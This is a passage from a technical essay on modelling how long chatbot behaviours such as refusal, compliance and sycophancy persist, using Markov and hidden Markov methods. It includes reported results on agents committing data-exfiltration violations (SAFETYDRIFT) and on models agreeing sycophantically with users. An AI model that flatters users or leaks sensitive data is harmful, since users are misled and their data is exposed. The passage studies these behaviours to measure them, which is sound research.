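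A plateau in the timescales can't replace the Chapman-Kolmogorov test. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) points out that the eigenvectors can change with the lag even when the eigenvalues give constant timescales, and in a Markov chain neither should change. In *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics*, Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2024) saw the two tests disagree on a simulation of the protein HP35, which folded about 30 times in 300 microseconds. One way of estimating the transition matrix between 12 modes matched the reference timescales much better than simple counting did, but its predictions in the Chapman-Kolmogorov test were hardly any better.

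### Why a passed test is not proof

Every Markov chain satisfies the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, but so do some processes with memory. *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes* (Canturk and Breuer, 2024) quotes Joseph Doob's recollection that William Feller didn't believe this at first, but then constructed a simple example.

In a similar example, a chatbot's replies come in blocks of three. For each of the first two, it independently refuses or answers with equal probability. The third is a refusal if the first two were alike and an answer if they differed. No single reply helps predict any other, so every entry of the transition matrix is 0.5 at every lag, and the model passes the test perfectly. But the first two replies of a block together determine the third.

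Feller considered such processes pathological. Canturk and Breuer disagree, because modifying an ordinary Markov chain can produce one. A chatbot seems unlikely to follow the rule above, but an analyst has more common reasons to distrust a pass. With little data, the error bars are so wide that almost any model passes. Both tests also compare the model with the data used to build it, so they can't detect a mode that no conversation entered or correct for one that a single conversation entered by chance.

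In a one-millisecond simulation of the protein BPTI, Noé and colleagues found that the slowest timescale, about 40 microseconds, was nearly constant across lags. But the protein entered and left the state responsible for it only once, so they call the figure a rough estimate.

### Separating label errors from real switches

In a hidden Markov model, each label is evidence about a mode that is not observed directly. The model has a transition matrix between the hidden modes and a table of the probability of each label in each mode. For the chatbot above, the correct model has exit probabilities of 0.05 and a 10% chance of the wrong label.

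The true eigenvalue and the label error rate can both be estimated from the observed eigenvalues at two lags, which are 0.576 at lag 1 and 0.518 at lag 2. Label errors shrink both by the same factor, so their ratio is the true eigenvalue, 0.90. Dividing 0.576 by 0.90 gives the factor, 0.64, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%. The estimated timescale is sensitive to the ratio, since 0.87 would give 7.2 turns and 0.93 would give 13.8.

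Researchers fit the model to whole sequences with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at both tables, uses all the labels in a conversation to calculate how likely each mode is at each turn, re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats. A single "complies" label in the middle of ten refusals then counts mostly as a labeling error.

Noé and colleagues prove that a hidden Markov model can describe the slow motion exactly even when the observed states are badly chosen, provided that there is a clear spectral gap and the system spends almost no time between modes. They tested this on a particle in two wells, with the dividing line cutting through one well instead of running between them. The hidden Markov model's estimate reached the true timescale at a short lag and stayed there as the lag increased, while the ordinary Markov model's estimate was far off at every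 usable lag.

These models are harder to fit. The fit may have several local optima, so the starting guess matters, and Noé and colleagues take theirs from PCCA+. Too many hidden modes can also make the estimates worse. In one of their tests, the data behaved like a two-mode system, and adding a third mode made the estimate of the slowest timescale less accurate.

One can check the model by using it to predict the apparent timescale that an ordinary analysis would find at each lag. A good model of the mislabeled chatbot should reproduce the whole rise, from 1.8 turns at lag 1 to 7.8 turns at lag 20.

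In safety research, a lone "complies" label may also mark a real harmful reply. The chatbot with perfect labels went back to refusing after half of its first compliant replies, and a model with two hidden modes would probably classify many of these lapses as judge errors. The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent from turn to turn. If the judge misreads a user's fiction as a real request throughout a conversation, its errors persist, and the model will treat them as a mode. Measuring the error rate on hand-checked replies seems safer than inferring it with the model.

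Ngo and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: classifying windows of time instead of single observations. They group windows that have similar distributions of measurements. For three small proteins, each described by a single number, this raised the estimated timescales from 0.25, 0.05 and 0.1 microseconds to 22.6, 2 and 3 microseconds, close to estimates from much richer descriptions. But they recommend windows about a tenth as long as the timescale. For a mode with a timescale of 9.5 turns, that is about one turn, so the method would need much slower modes.

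### Putting memory into the model

A higher-order Markov chain bases its prediction on the last few labels instead of only the latest one. Using two labels fully corrected the estimate for the chatbot whose first compliant reply was special, but adding labels doesn't fully correct for random label errors. With the 10% judge and a lag of one turn, the estimated timescale is 1.8 turns using one label, 3.9 using two and about 6 using three, still well short of 9.5.

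No finite number of labels is enough in that case, because every earlier label adds a little evidence about the true mode. Schwantes and colleagues note that the observations in a hidden Markov model are not Markovian when different modes can produce the same observation. *Inferring Markov Chains* shows that when one fits ordinary Markov chains to such a source, the selection method selects higher orders as the amount of data grows.

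Increasing a Markov model's order, the number of past states it uses to predict the next one, never worsens its fit to the same data. *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network (2020)* explains that picking the order with the highest likelihood therefore always selects the largest order considered. The usual remedies are to penalize extra parameters or to test predictions on held-out data.

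*Exact test for Markov order* (Pethel and Hahs, 2013) describes a test that works for samples of any size. It compares the original sequence with random rearrangements that have the same first state, the same last state and the same number of transitions of each kind. These rearrangements preserve everything a first-order chain can represent, but no further memory. If the last two states predict the next one better in the original than in nearly all of the rearrangements, the current state alone isn't enough to predict the next.

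In Pethel and Hahs's experiments with four possible states, about 100 observations were enough to test for first- or second-order chains, and 400 were enough for fourth-order chains. A conventional chi-squared test of fourth-order chains with 400 observations rejected the correct order 74% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. However, Pethel and Hahs deliberately gave their test processes strong memory, and their method is poorly suited to conversations that stay in one mode for many turns. If a chatbot refuses for ten turns and then complies for ten, no other sequence has the same first and last states and the same transition counts, so the conversation contributes nothing to the test.

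A generalized master equation keeps the same few states but adds explicit terms for the past. For conversations, which advance in whole turns, we can write it as

T(n+1) = K₀T(n) + K₁T(n−1) + … + KₙT(0),

where T(0) is the matrix for no change at all. The matrices K form the memory kernel, which determines how much each earlier turn still matters. We can solve for them one at a time. K₀ is T(1), and K₁ is T(2) − T(1)², which is exactly the error of the Chapman-Kolmogorov test at two turns. For a Markov chain, K₁ and all later terms are zero.

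If the memory fades quickly, the analyst can measure the first few terms, set the rest to zero and use the equation to make predictions for much longer times. For the chatbot with the 10% judge, this method gives a timescale of 9.1 turns from the matrices at lags 1 to 5, while the ordinary estimate at lag 5 is 5.1 turns.

That calculation assumes the matrices are known exactly. By the fifth term, the memory's effect on the second eigenvector is only 0.006, which is smaller than the sampling error in a few thousand turns. Sartore and colleagues warn that noise can seriously distort the kernel even in molecular data. *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory (2023)* also reports that the kernel can be hard to determine, although including it allows much shorter lags and so reduces the simulation needed.

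Sartore and colleagues also compared the methods on a toy system of four states in a row, merged into two modes. When moves within a mode were as likely as moves between modes, simple counting put the timescale at just over half its true value, while the memory method was off by 9%. When moves between modes were five times as likely, the errors were 87% for simple counting and 27% for the memory method, so memory terms can't fully correct for a bad choice of modes.

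### When the timescale is too long

Most of the errors described so far make a mode look too short-lived. A flexible model such as a neural network can cause the opposite error by fitting patterns that persist in its training data only by chance.

Cross-validated VAMP scores guard against this. The analyst might divide 200 conversations into five groups of 40, fit the model to four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Voelz writes in the roundtable that cross-validation matters most when researchers try many models. In the same collection, Antonia Mey, Feliks Nüske and Stefan Klus consider it a good sign when a range of reasonable settings gives similar scores.

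VAMP-2 scores can also be used to compare judges. At a lag of one turn, perfect labels for our chatbot would score 1.81, while labels with 10% errors would score 1.33. The judges have to be scored at the same lag, because eigenvalues shrink as the lag grows. The comparison can still mislead, because a judge whose labels mostly depend on the topic would score very well if topics rarely change.

To get a baseline, the analyst can shuffle the turns and repeat the whole analysis, including training the neural network. If the shuffled conversations still give a timescale of 50 turns, a similar result from the real conversations is no evidence of a mode. *Statistical analysis of Gene and Intergenic DNA Sequences* applies this idea to DNA, where shuffling a sequence preserves how often each letter occurs but destroys any pattern in the order of the letters.

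O'Connor and Huang's rough check flags a learned model if its slowest timescale is at least ten times that of an ordinary tICA-based model. The check is worth running, but noisy labels alone could trigger it. If the true timescale is 9.5 turns and the judge mislabels 20% of turns, the ordinary estimate at lag 1 is 0.9 turns, so a learned model with the correct timescale would be flagged. Ngo and colleagues' corrected timescales for three proteins were 30 to 90 times their first estimates, and other evidence supported the corrected values.

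A few much longer conversations would provide a more independent check. Sartore and colleagues cut their 300-microsecond simulation into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds, although the protein takes about 2 microseconds to fold. The pieces gave nearly the same timescales as the whole. A chatbot researcher could similarly cut 50 conversations of 200 turns into 20-turn pieces and compare the estimated dwell times with the stays in the full transcripts. Agreement would support the method, but not necessarily the results of ordinary 20-turn tests. Sartore and colleagues caution that their pieces started from points in a long run that had already crossed between the modes many times. Tests that always begin with a fresh conversation lack that advantage.

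## What if the rules differ between conversations or change from turn to turn?

When we estimate a transition matrix from pooled conversations, we assume that they all follow the same rules and that the rules don't change from turn to turn. But conversations differ in their users, topics and instructions, and the model has more text to read at every turn. Ignoring these differences can produce a timescale that doesn't describe any of the conversations.

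### Persistence without memory

Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask about explosives and half about cleaning products. The chatbot refuses each explosives question with probability 0.9 and each cleaning question with probability 0.1, whatever it did on earlier turns, so the second eigenvalue is zero for each kind of conversation.

Now pool the two kinds. Half of all replies are refusals, and 90% of the refusals come from conversations about explosives. The probability that one refusal follows another is therefore

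0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

By the same reasoning, a refusal follows an answer with probability 0.18. The second eigenvalue is 0.64, the difference between this and the 0.82 probability that a refusal follows another refusal. It is the same at every lag, because a refusal at turn 2 is equally good evidence of the topic at turn 3 and at turn 20.

| Lag in turns | Second eigenvalue | Apparent timescale | Refusal after refusal, predicted from the one-turn matrix | Refusal after refusal, counted directly |
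|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.2 turns | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 11.2 turns | 55% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 22.4 turns | 51% | 82% |
| 19 | 0.64 | 42.6 turns | 50% | 82% |

The apparent timescale is 2.24 times the lag, so it never levels off as the lag increases. An analyst who picked a lag of ten turns would report that the chatbot gets stuck for about 22 turns, even though its replies within a conversation are independent.

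The eigenvalue still measures how much the conversations differ. The refusal rate has a variance of 0.16 across conversations, and single replies have a variance of 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives the eigenvalue, 0.64.

Label errors and badly merged states also make the timescale rise with the lag, but in those cases it eventually levels off. With only 20 turns, it may be hard to tell whether the timescale will level off.

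### Movers and stayers

Sociologists met this problem in the 1950s, when Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy used quarterly Social Security records to fit a Markov chain to American workers' moves between industries (described in Singer and Spilerman, 1976, *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys*). They multiplied the matrix of quarterly transition probabilities by itself to predict where workers would be 4, 8 and 11 quarters later. In every industry, more workers had stayed than the chain predicted, and the gap grew with time.

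Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy's solution was the mover-stayer model. A fraction sᵢ of the workers in industry i never move, and the rest follow a Markov chain with transition matrix M. The probability of being in the same industry k quarters later is then

sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)(Mᵏ)ᵢᵢ.

As k grows, a Markov chain forgets where a mover started, but the stayers are still there. The model explained much of the gap.

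Stayers also make the exit rate seem to fall over time. Suppose a chatbot starts every conversation by refusing. In 40% of conversations (the stayers) it never stops, and in the other 60% (the movers) it begins to comply with probability 0.10 per turn. On the first turn, 6% of all conversations leave refusal. Of those still refusing after 20 turns, only about 1.5% leave on the next turn, because most of the movers have already left. An analyst might conclude that refusal becomes more persistent the longer it lasts, although the exit probability has not changed in any conversation.

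*Survival Analysis, Master Equation, Efficient Simulation of Path-Related Quantities* derives the overall exit rate for a mixture of two hidden groups, each with a constant exit rate. The overall rate starts at the average of the two and falls toward the slower one. If the system instead must pass through two hidden stages before leaving, the overall exit rate starts at zero and rises. A rising exit rate therefore can't come from a mixture of constant rates.

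There may be many groups rather than two. Spilerman let each person have a different constant rate of moving, drawn from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. If we apply this to exits from a mode, the share that has not left by time t is

(β/(β + t))^α.

With α = 1 and β = 20, the average exit rate is 0.05 per turn. Half of the conversations are still in the mode after 20 turns, and 17% are after 100. If every conversation had an exit rate of 0.05, those figures would be 37% and less than 1%. The mean dwell time is infinite because a few conversations have exit rates very close to zero. The average exit rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the longest stays last.

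A mover-stayer model that fits well doesn't prove that there are two types. Davies and Crouchley (1986), in *The Mover-Stayer Model*, argue that the model's frequent success can plausibly be explained without them. The number of stayers is also hard to estimate from short conversations. In the example with 40% stayers, 47% of conversations are still in their first run of refusals after 20 turns. A chatbot with no stayers and a single exit probability of 0.037 per turn would give the same figure. After 100 turns, the figure would be 40% with the stayers and 2% without them.

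The ordinary model also fixes each person's type at the start. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (Musta and Vittorietti, 2025) lets movers become stayers, and uses students who might transfer between Italian universities as its example. A student who hasn't transferred may have been a stayer all along, may have become one at some point, or may still transfer later. The data don't show which of these is true, so the model relies on assumed formulas for the probabilities. Even then, several sets of parameters may fit a moderately sized sample equally well. The same three possibilities apply to a chatbot that has refused for 20 turns.

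### Does one concession cause the next?

Economists use the term "true state dependence" when an event changes the chance of its happening again. In spurious state dependence, the event only reveals a difference that was already there. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) explains the distinction with people who draw red and black balls from urns and put them back.

In one version, each person's urn has a different, fixed mix of colors. Past draws help predict later ones only because they reveal what is in the urn. Our chatbot with two topics works this way. In another version, everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. This is true state dependence, and jailbreak lock-in would work the same way if each concession made the next more likely.

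Heckman also describes urns whose contents change at random, regardless of what the person draws. Past draws then help predict later ones, but less and less as time passes. A user whose mood slowly changes could have this effect on a chatbot. The conversation would have a real timescale, but the chatbot's own replies wouldn't be keeping it in the mode.

These distinctions affect what a developer should do. In Heckman's example, a short-term jobs program has lasting benefits if being out of work makes people less employable, but not if some people are just more prone to unemployment. Similarly, preventing a chatbot's first concession would protect the rest of the conversation only if that concession itself makes later ones more likely.

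Heckman studied the employment of married women. For those past their childbearing years, having worked before made working now more likely, even after he accounted for differences between women. But methods that handled those differences poorly greatly exaggerated the effect.

One way to test for memory is to shuffle the turns within each conversation. If a conversation has a fixed refusal rate and no memory, every order of its replies is equally likely, so shuffling makes no difference on average. The chatbot with two topics has an eigenvalue of 0.64 both before and after shuffling. For a chatbot that really has two modes, with an exit probability of 0.05 from each, shuffling 20-turn conversations lowers the one-turn eigenvalue from 0.90 to 0.53. The eigenvalue doesn't fall to zero because some conversations stay in one mode for nearly all their turns.

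A drop shows that order matters, but not why. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that, in a similar test for repeated choices, rejecting the hypothesis that order is irrelevant doesn't distinguish true state dependence from random influences that last several periods, or from changes in a person's type.

Another remedy is to give each conversation its own average and look only at departures from it, but this overcorrects when conversations are short. For the chatbot with two real modes, regressing each label on the previous one with a separate intercept for each 20-turn conversation gives an eigenvalue of 0.77 instead of 0.90, and a timescale of 3.9 turns instead of 9.5. Adding more conversations doesn't fix this, because each adds another intercept to estimate from 20 turns. Longer conversations reduce the error, and with 200 turns each the timescale would be 8.6 turns.

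Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* avoids it by conditioning on summaries of each person's record, which removes the individual intercepts. But *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025), which uses a related method, notes that true and spurious dependence are still hard to separate when each person is observed only a few times.

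To look for hidden differences between conversations, researchers can take 20 transcripts that end in a refusal and generate the next turn 400 times for each. If all of them have an exit probability of 0.05, each should produce about 20 exits, give or take 4 or 5. If some produce 5 and others 60, the transcripts labeled "refusing" differ in ways that affect the exit probability. To test whether one concession causes the next, researchers can replace the first with a refusal and continue both versions.

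### A risk ranking that pooling reversed

Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026) gives a real example of what pooling can do. They ran an agent (a language model that uses tools such as email and file storage) on 40 simulated tasks and recorded its actions in 357 traces. They labeled each step safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, accessing credentials is an elevated risk, and irreversibly sending sensitive data over the network is a violation. They fitted a five-state chain to 2,375 transitions from 285 of the traces.

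Strangely, in the pooled chain an agent in the mild state was more likely to commit a violation within five steps (46.3%) than an agent in the critical state (29.5%). Part of the reason is that agents in the mild state jumped directly to the violated state on 13% of steps, while agents in the critical state stayed there on 93%.

The other reason is the mix of tasks. Mild states occurred disproportionately often in research and communication tasks, where every trace ended in a violation. Critical states occurred in all four categories, including system administration and code debugging, where violations were rare. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each category, higher risk levels had higher violation probabilities, as expected.

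| Task category | Traces | Share with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56 to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | Under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% | Under 5% from any state |

The labels may exaggerate the contrast between categories because they depend mostly on which tool the agent used and which files it had opened. An email counts as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive data first, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. A pooled chain would still be misleading in the same way, whatever made the categories differ.

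They also tested whether the next state depended on more than the present one. A chain that used only the present state predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Using two states raised this to 81.6%, and three to 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejected the one-state chain, even though they had designed the states to carry history by recording the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent had used so far.

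Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the improvement to memory, but differences between tasks could also contribute. In our example with explosives and cleaning products, the best possible prediction is right 82% of the time with one or two past labels and 88% with three, even though the replies are independent within each conversation. Accuracy rises only because the extra labels make the topic easier to guess. Repeating the comparison within each task category would show how much of the improvement remains.

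### When the user stops pressing

The rules can also change during a conversation. As the context grows, the original instructions become a smaller part of it, and the model may follow them less closely. Some programs replace older turns with a summary when the context gets long, which could change the transition probabilities at a single turn. Users may also get frustrated and try something else.

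The share of refusals can change from turn to turn even when the matrix stays the same. If every conversation starts with a refusal, for example, the share will fall toward its long-run value. Koltai, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal data-driven estimation of generalized Markov state models for non-equilibrium dynamics*, treat such data as a much milder problem than changing rules. They simulated a particle in two wells, starting from points that were not in equilibrium. With the space divided into 77 small cells, 100,000 short runs gave an estimated timescale of 89.6, compared with the true value of 84.1.

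Rules that change from turn to turn distort the analysis more than rules that differ between conversations. For example, a user might spend ten turns pressing a chatbot to comply and then give up. While the user presses, the chatbot enters the complying mode with probability 0.20 per turn and leaves it with probability 0.02. Afterward, it enters with probability 0.02 and leaves with probability 0.20. All conversations start outside the mode and last 20 turns, and an analyst fits one transition matrix to all of them.

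| | Share complying at turn 10 | Share complying at turn 20 | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 83% | 15% | 91% while pressing, 9% afterward |
| One pooled matrix | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The pooled matrix has entry and exit probabilities of about 0.10 each. It misses both the rise and the fall, and its equilibrium doesn't apply to either phase. It also gives the wrong mean dwell time, about 10 turns, while the true exit probabilities imply 50 turns under constant pressure and 5 without it.

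The implied timescale still looks reasonable. It is 4.6 turns for the pooled matrix and 4.0 in each phase, because the entry and exit probabilities have nearly the same sum in all three cases. A plausible timescale is therefore not evidence that the rest of the model is right.

At a lag of five turns, the pooled timescale falls to 3.1 turns. If the rules are fixed and satisfy detailed balance, and the data come from equilibrium, the timescale can rise or stay flat as the lag grows, but it can fall only by chance. A clear fall is therefore a reason to suspect that one of these conditions doesn't hold. Changing rules don't always make the timescale fall, though. Singer and Spilerman show that if everyone becomes less likely to move as time passes, people can stay put more often than a Markov chain predicts, much as they do in a mixture of movers and stayers.

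### Testing for change

Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, developed tests of whether transition probabilities are constant. The chi-squared version estimates a separate matrix for each period and measures how far it lies from the pooled one:

χ² = Σ nᵢ(t) (p̂ᵢⱼ(t) − p̂ᵢⱼ)² / p̂ᵢⱼ,

where nᵢ(t) is the number of transitions that start in state i during period t, and the sum runs over all periods and pairs of states. With two states and two periods, constant rules would give a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time. In the example of the user who gives up, even 20 conversations would typically give more than 30.

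Changes are rarely so large, and the test isn't always reliable. Tan and Yilmaz found that, on simulated time series, it was poor at both avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes. The test also treats transitions as independent, so anyone analyzing a chatbot should set the threshold by shuffling or resampling whole conversations.

Differences between conversations can also make the test give the wrong result. If 40% of conversations never leave refusal, the pooled exit rate falls from 6% to 1.5%, and the test will eventually detect this as a change in the rules. The chatbot with two topics passes the test because its pooled matrix is the same on every turn, even though that matrix describes neither topic.

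If the rules change from turn to turn, the analyst can estimate a separate matrix for each turn, but this takes far more data. With 200 conversations split evenly between two modes, only about 100 are in each mode at a given turn. If the exit probability is 0.05, the standard error of its estimate is 0.022, compared with 0.005 when the analyst pools all 19 transitions. Matching the pooled precision at every turn would take 3,800 conversations.

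Dividing conversations into two or three phases needs much less data. The boundaries should come from known events, such as the program compacting the context or the user changing strategy. An analyst who tries every possible boundary and keeps the one that gives the biggest difference will find phases in data that have none.

A researcher can also remove some of the change by using a simulated user with a fixed strategy. If another language model plays the user, its behavior may change as its context grows, so it might be better to show it only the chatbot's latest reply. Holding the question fixed also removes differences in topic, which is especially useful for refusal data. But the results then apply to only one kind of user, and the chatbot's context still grows.

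### Exit rates that depend on time already spent

Sometimes the chance of leaving a mode depends on how long the conversation has been in it. A simple case is the chatbot that returned to refusing with probability 0.5 after its first compliant reply and 0.05 after later ones. Singer and Spilerman report that workers also become less likely to leave an occupation the longer they have been in it. Sociologists call this cumulative inertia.

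A semi-Markov model allows for this. It keeps the table of where the system goes when it moves, but lets the exit rate depend on the time since the last move. One of Singer and Spilerman's suggestions is

h(u) = γ₁γ₂u^(γ₂ − 1),

where u is the time already spent in the state. With γ₂ = 1 the exit rate is constant. With γ₂ = 0.5 it halves whenever the time spent quadruples.

The formula needs only two parameters for each mode, while estimating a separate exit probability for every length of stay would require many more. Of 100 stays in the complying mode of the chatbot above, 50 end after one turn, and only two or three end on each of the following turns.

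It also matters whether the statistical model counts time from the last switch or from the start of the conversation. A semi-Markov model restarts the clock at every switch, so a chatbot that returns to refusing and then complies again is as likely to leave the compliant mode as it was the first time. Singer and Spilerman describe an alternative in which the clock starts at the beginning of a career and never restarts. For a chatbot, restarting the clock makes sense if an unbroken run of compliant replies sustains the mode, and letting it run makes sense if the length of the whole context does. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) separates the effect of the last choice from the effect of the time since the choice last changed, while allowing for stable differences between individuals.

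Either inertia or a mixture of movers and stayers can produce a falling exit rate. Conversations with several stays in the same mode can help distinguish the two. If the conversations differ, one with a long first stay will tend to have a long second stay, whereas the two lengths are unrelated if all the conversations follow the same semi-Markov model. Few 20-turn conversations contain two complete stays in a slow mode, so this comparison needs longer conversations.

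### Modes that move

The behavior in a mode may also change during a conversation. Suppose that at turn 5, a chatbot refuses in half of its conversations and gives hedged answers in the other half. By turn 15, it has become more compliant in both groups. Of the conversations where it refused at turn 5, 90% now have hedged answers and 10% have full answers. Of those where it hedged, 90% now have full answers and 10% still have hedged ones.

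The two groups have hardly mixed, since most of the conversations that were more resistant at the earlier turn are still in the more resistant group at the later one. But only 5% of the conversations have the same label at both turns, so an analyst who follows the labels will find almost no persistence.

Koltai and colleagues describe such groups as coherent sets. A coherent pair is one set at the start of a period and another at the end. Nearly everything that starts in the first set finishes in the second, and little else does. In the example, refusals at turn 5 pair with hedged answers at turn 15, and hedged answers at turn 5 pair with full answers at turn 15.

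To find these pairs, the analyst describes each conversation at both turns with a list of features, such as indicators for each label. C₀₀ and C₁₁ record how the features vary together at the first turn and at the second, and C₀₁ how they vary between the two. The analyst then computes the singular values of

C₁₁^(−1/2) C₀₁ C₀₀^(−1/2).

The first singular value is 1. The number of other singular values close to 1 suggests how many further groups have stayed separate, and their singular vectors show which states belong to each group at the start and at the end. In our example, the second singular value is 0.8. The calculation is the same as in VAMP, so it doesn't require an equilibrium.

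Koltai and colleagues tested the idea on a particle in a landscape with three wells that slowly slid sideways until each was where its neighbor had been. Someone who labeled the particle by its position would think it had changed wells when it had only moved with its own. The singular values were 1, 0.734, 0.536 and approximately 0, which correctly indicated three groups. The particle finished in its starting well 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the well.

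The result depends on where the particles start. When Koltai and colleagues put particles only in the left and right wells, the third singular value fell to 0.030, and the analysis grouped the middle and right wells into one set. A researcher who starts every chat with the same prompt could similarly miss a distinction that matters among ordinary users.

Finding coherent sets also takes many conversations, because each conversation provides only one pair of observations for a given pair of turns. With 200 conversations and 20 equally common microstates, two unrelated sets of labels would give a second singular value of about 0.6 by chance, compared with about 0.2 for four microstates. The analyst should therefore use few states and check the groups on held-out conversations.

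### What holds without fixed rules

Even when the rules change, the probability of going from one state at a given turn to another at a later turn has a clear meaning. In the example of the user who gives up, a conversation in the complying mode at turn 10 has a 17% chance of being in it at turn 20, compared with 8% for a conversation outside the mode at turn 10. An analyst can estimate both probabilities directly by counting conversations.

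If the Markov property holds, the matrices for successive turns can also be multiplied together, as long as they stay in order. If the user presses for ten turns and then stops, 15% of conversations are in the complying mode at turn 20. If the user is relaxed for ten turns and then starts pressing, the share is 84%, even though the same two matrices apply for the same number of turns. The Chapman-Kolmogorov test still works if its prediction comes from the separate matrices in the right order.

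Estimating the average time to reach a mode from a fresh start requires even fewer assumptions. In a roundtable with colleagues, Zuckerman explains that trajectories restarted from the beginning whenever they reach the target give an unbiased estimate of this time, at any lag and with any division into states. For a chatbot, this means running each conversation until the model first complies, then starting a new one. The average length of these conversations estimates the time correctly even if the rules change on every turn. But a researcher who stops every conversation at turn 20 learns only what share had complied by then.

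When the rules change from turn to turn, an equilibrium share and a single relaxation time have no direct meaning, because both describe what would happen if one matrix applied forever. Even the mean dwell time depends on when the stay begins. For the user who presses for ten turns, a chatbot complying at the start would continue for 13 turns on average, while one complying at turn 10 would continue for 5 more.

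Extrapolated to long runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori's pooled chain predicts that every agent will violate safety if it runs long enough, because the violated state has no exit and every other state can eventually lead to it. In the system administration and code debugging tasks, however, only 6 of 157 traces contained a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that real agents stop when they finish their tasks, and that the relevant figure is the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

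## How long do refusal, sycophancy and agreement persist?

A handful of published studies come close to running the whole procedure on chatbot dialogue, but none appears to have combined many microstates, several lag times, a search for a spectral gap and a Chapman-Kolmogorov test.

Some papers apply parts of metastable state analysis to text that isn't a conversation. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) follows a text as a model repeatedly fills in masked words. The text can stay in one "trap state" for hundreds or thousands of steps, but each step is a small edit, far less than a reply. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) follows sentences that a model processes repeatedly, for example by translating them into another language and back. It estimates a transition matrix from the first half of each chain and checks it against the second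 half. One minus the size of the matrix's second eigenvalue was between 0.30 and 0.41, depending on the dataset, which we calculate to be a timescale of two to three steps.

Two other studies of conversations track people's emotions, not how long a chatbot's behavior lasts. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) finds emotional states that last about three utterances in 57 clinical consultations. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) counts transitions between a simulated user's emotions, building each transition matrix from a single dialogue. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) tracks refusal through long chat logs, but its model has a setting that controls how smoothly the underlying quantity changes from turn to turn, so some of the persistence comes from the analyst's choice of that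 setting.

Ko and Geiping may have the most suitable data, since they recorded 20-turn debates as embeddings. However, their score for the separation between models' final regions is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints. That distance already includes both spreads, so the score always exceeds 1, and two models with the same distribution of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Each model also has only one region, so a model debating itself has no second mode to move to.

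### Twenty questions in a row

The best measurements of persistence come from *Old Habits Die Hard*, in which Simhi and colleagues tested three small open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. For each model, they built 100 conversations of 20 questions from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets contain trivia questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and two contain mostly harmful requests.

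The last two test sycophancy. In one, the user suggests a correct answer but says they are usually wrong, and the model counts as sycophantic if it doesn't confirm the answer. In the other, the user claims to be an expert and suggests a wrong answer, and the model counts as sycophantic if it agrees.

To keep each conversation on one subject, the researchers arranged the questions so that each was followed by the most similar one not yet used. They labeled the replies by key phrases, such as "I cannot" for a refusal. When they checked 900 labels by hand, 6.5% were wrong.

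They then fitted a two-state Markov chain to each dataset. The trace of its transition matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, which equals 1 plus the second eigenvalue. The table gives averages over the three models. We calculated the timescales ourselves from the published traces.

| Behavior and dataset | Behavior continues | Absence continues | Trace | Implied timescale |
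|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.8 turns |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.9 turns |
| Sycophancy, correct suggestion | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 0.9 turns |
| Sycophancy, wrong suggestion | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.5 turns |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0.5 turns |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.5 turns |

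The mean trace is 1.31, so a reply helps predict the next one. But the timescales are very short. Even for refusal, the chain implies that a label loses about two thirds of its predictive value after two turns. The SORRY-Bench traces differed between models, with a spread of 0.13, which corresponds to timescales from about 1.2 to 2.8 turns.

Runs of refusals last nine or ten turns on average (their dwell time), partly because the models refused about three quarters of these requests. At that rate, even independent replies would produce runs of about four refusals. In a two-state chain with second eigenvalue λ, persistence multiplies the average run length expected from independent replies by 1/(1 − λ). This factor is about 2.4 for refusal, 1.5 and 1.2 for the two kinds of sycophancy, and 1.1 to 1.2 for hallucination. Runs of agreeing with the self-described expert last only 1.3 turns on average.

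Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on sycophancy and hallucination, and measured traces between 0.99 and 1.40. They left out refusal because the providers' filters would have interfered, so the refusal figures come only from small models.

### Is it a trap?

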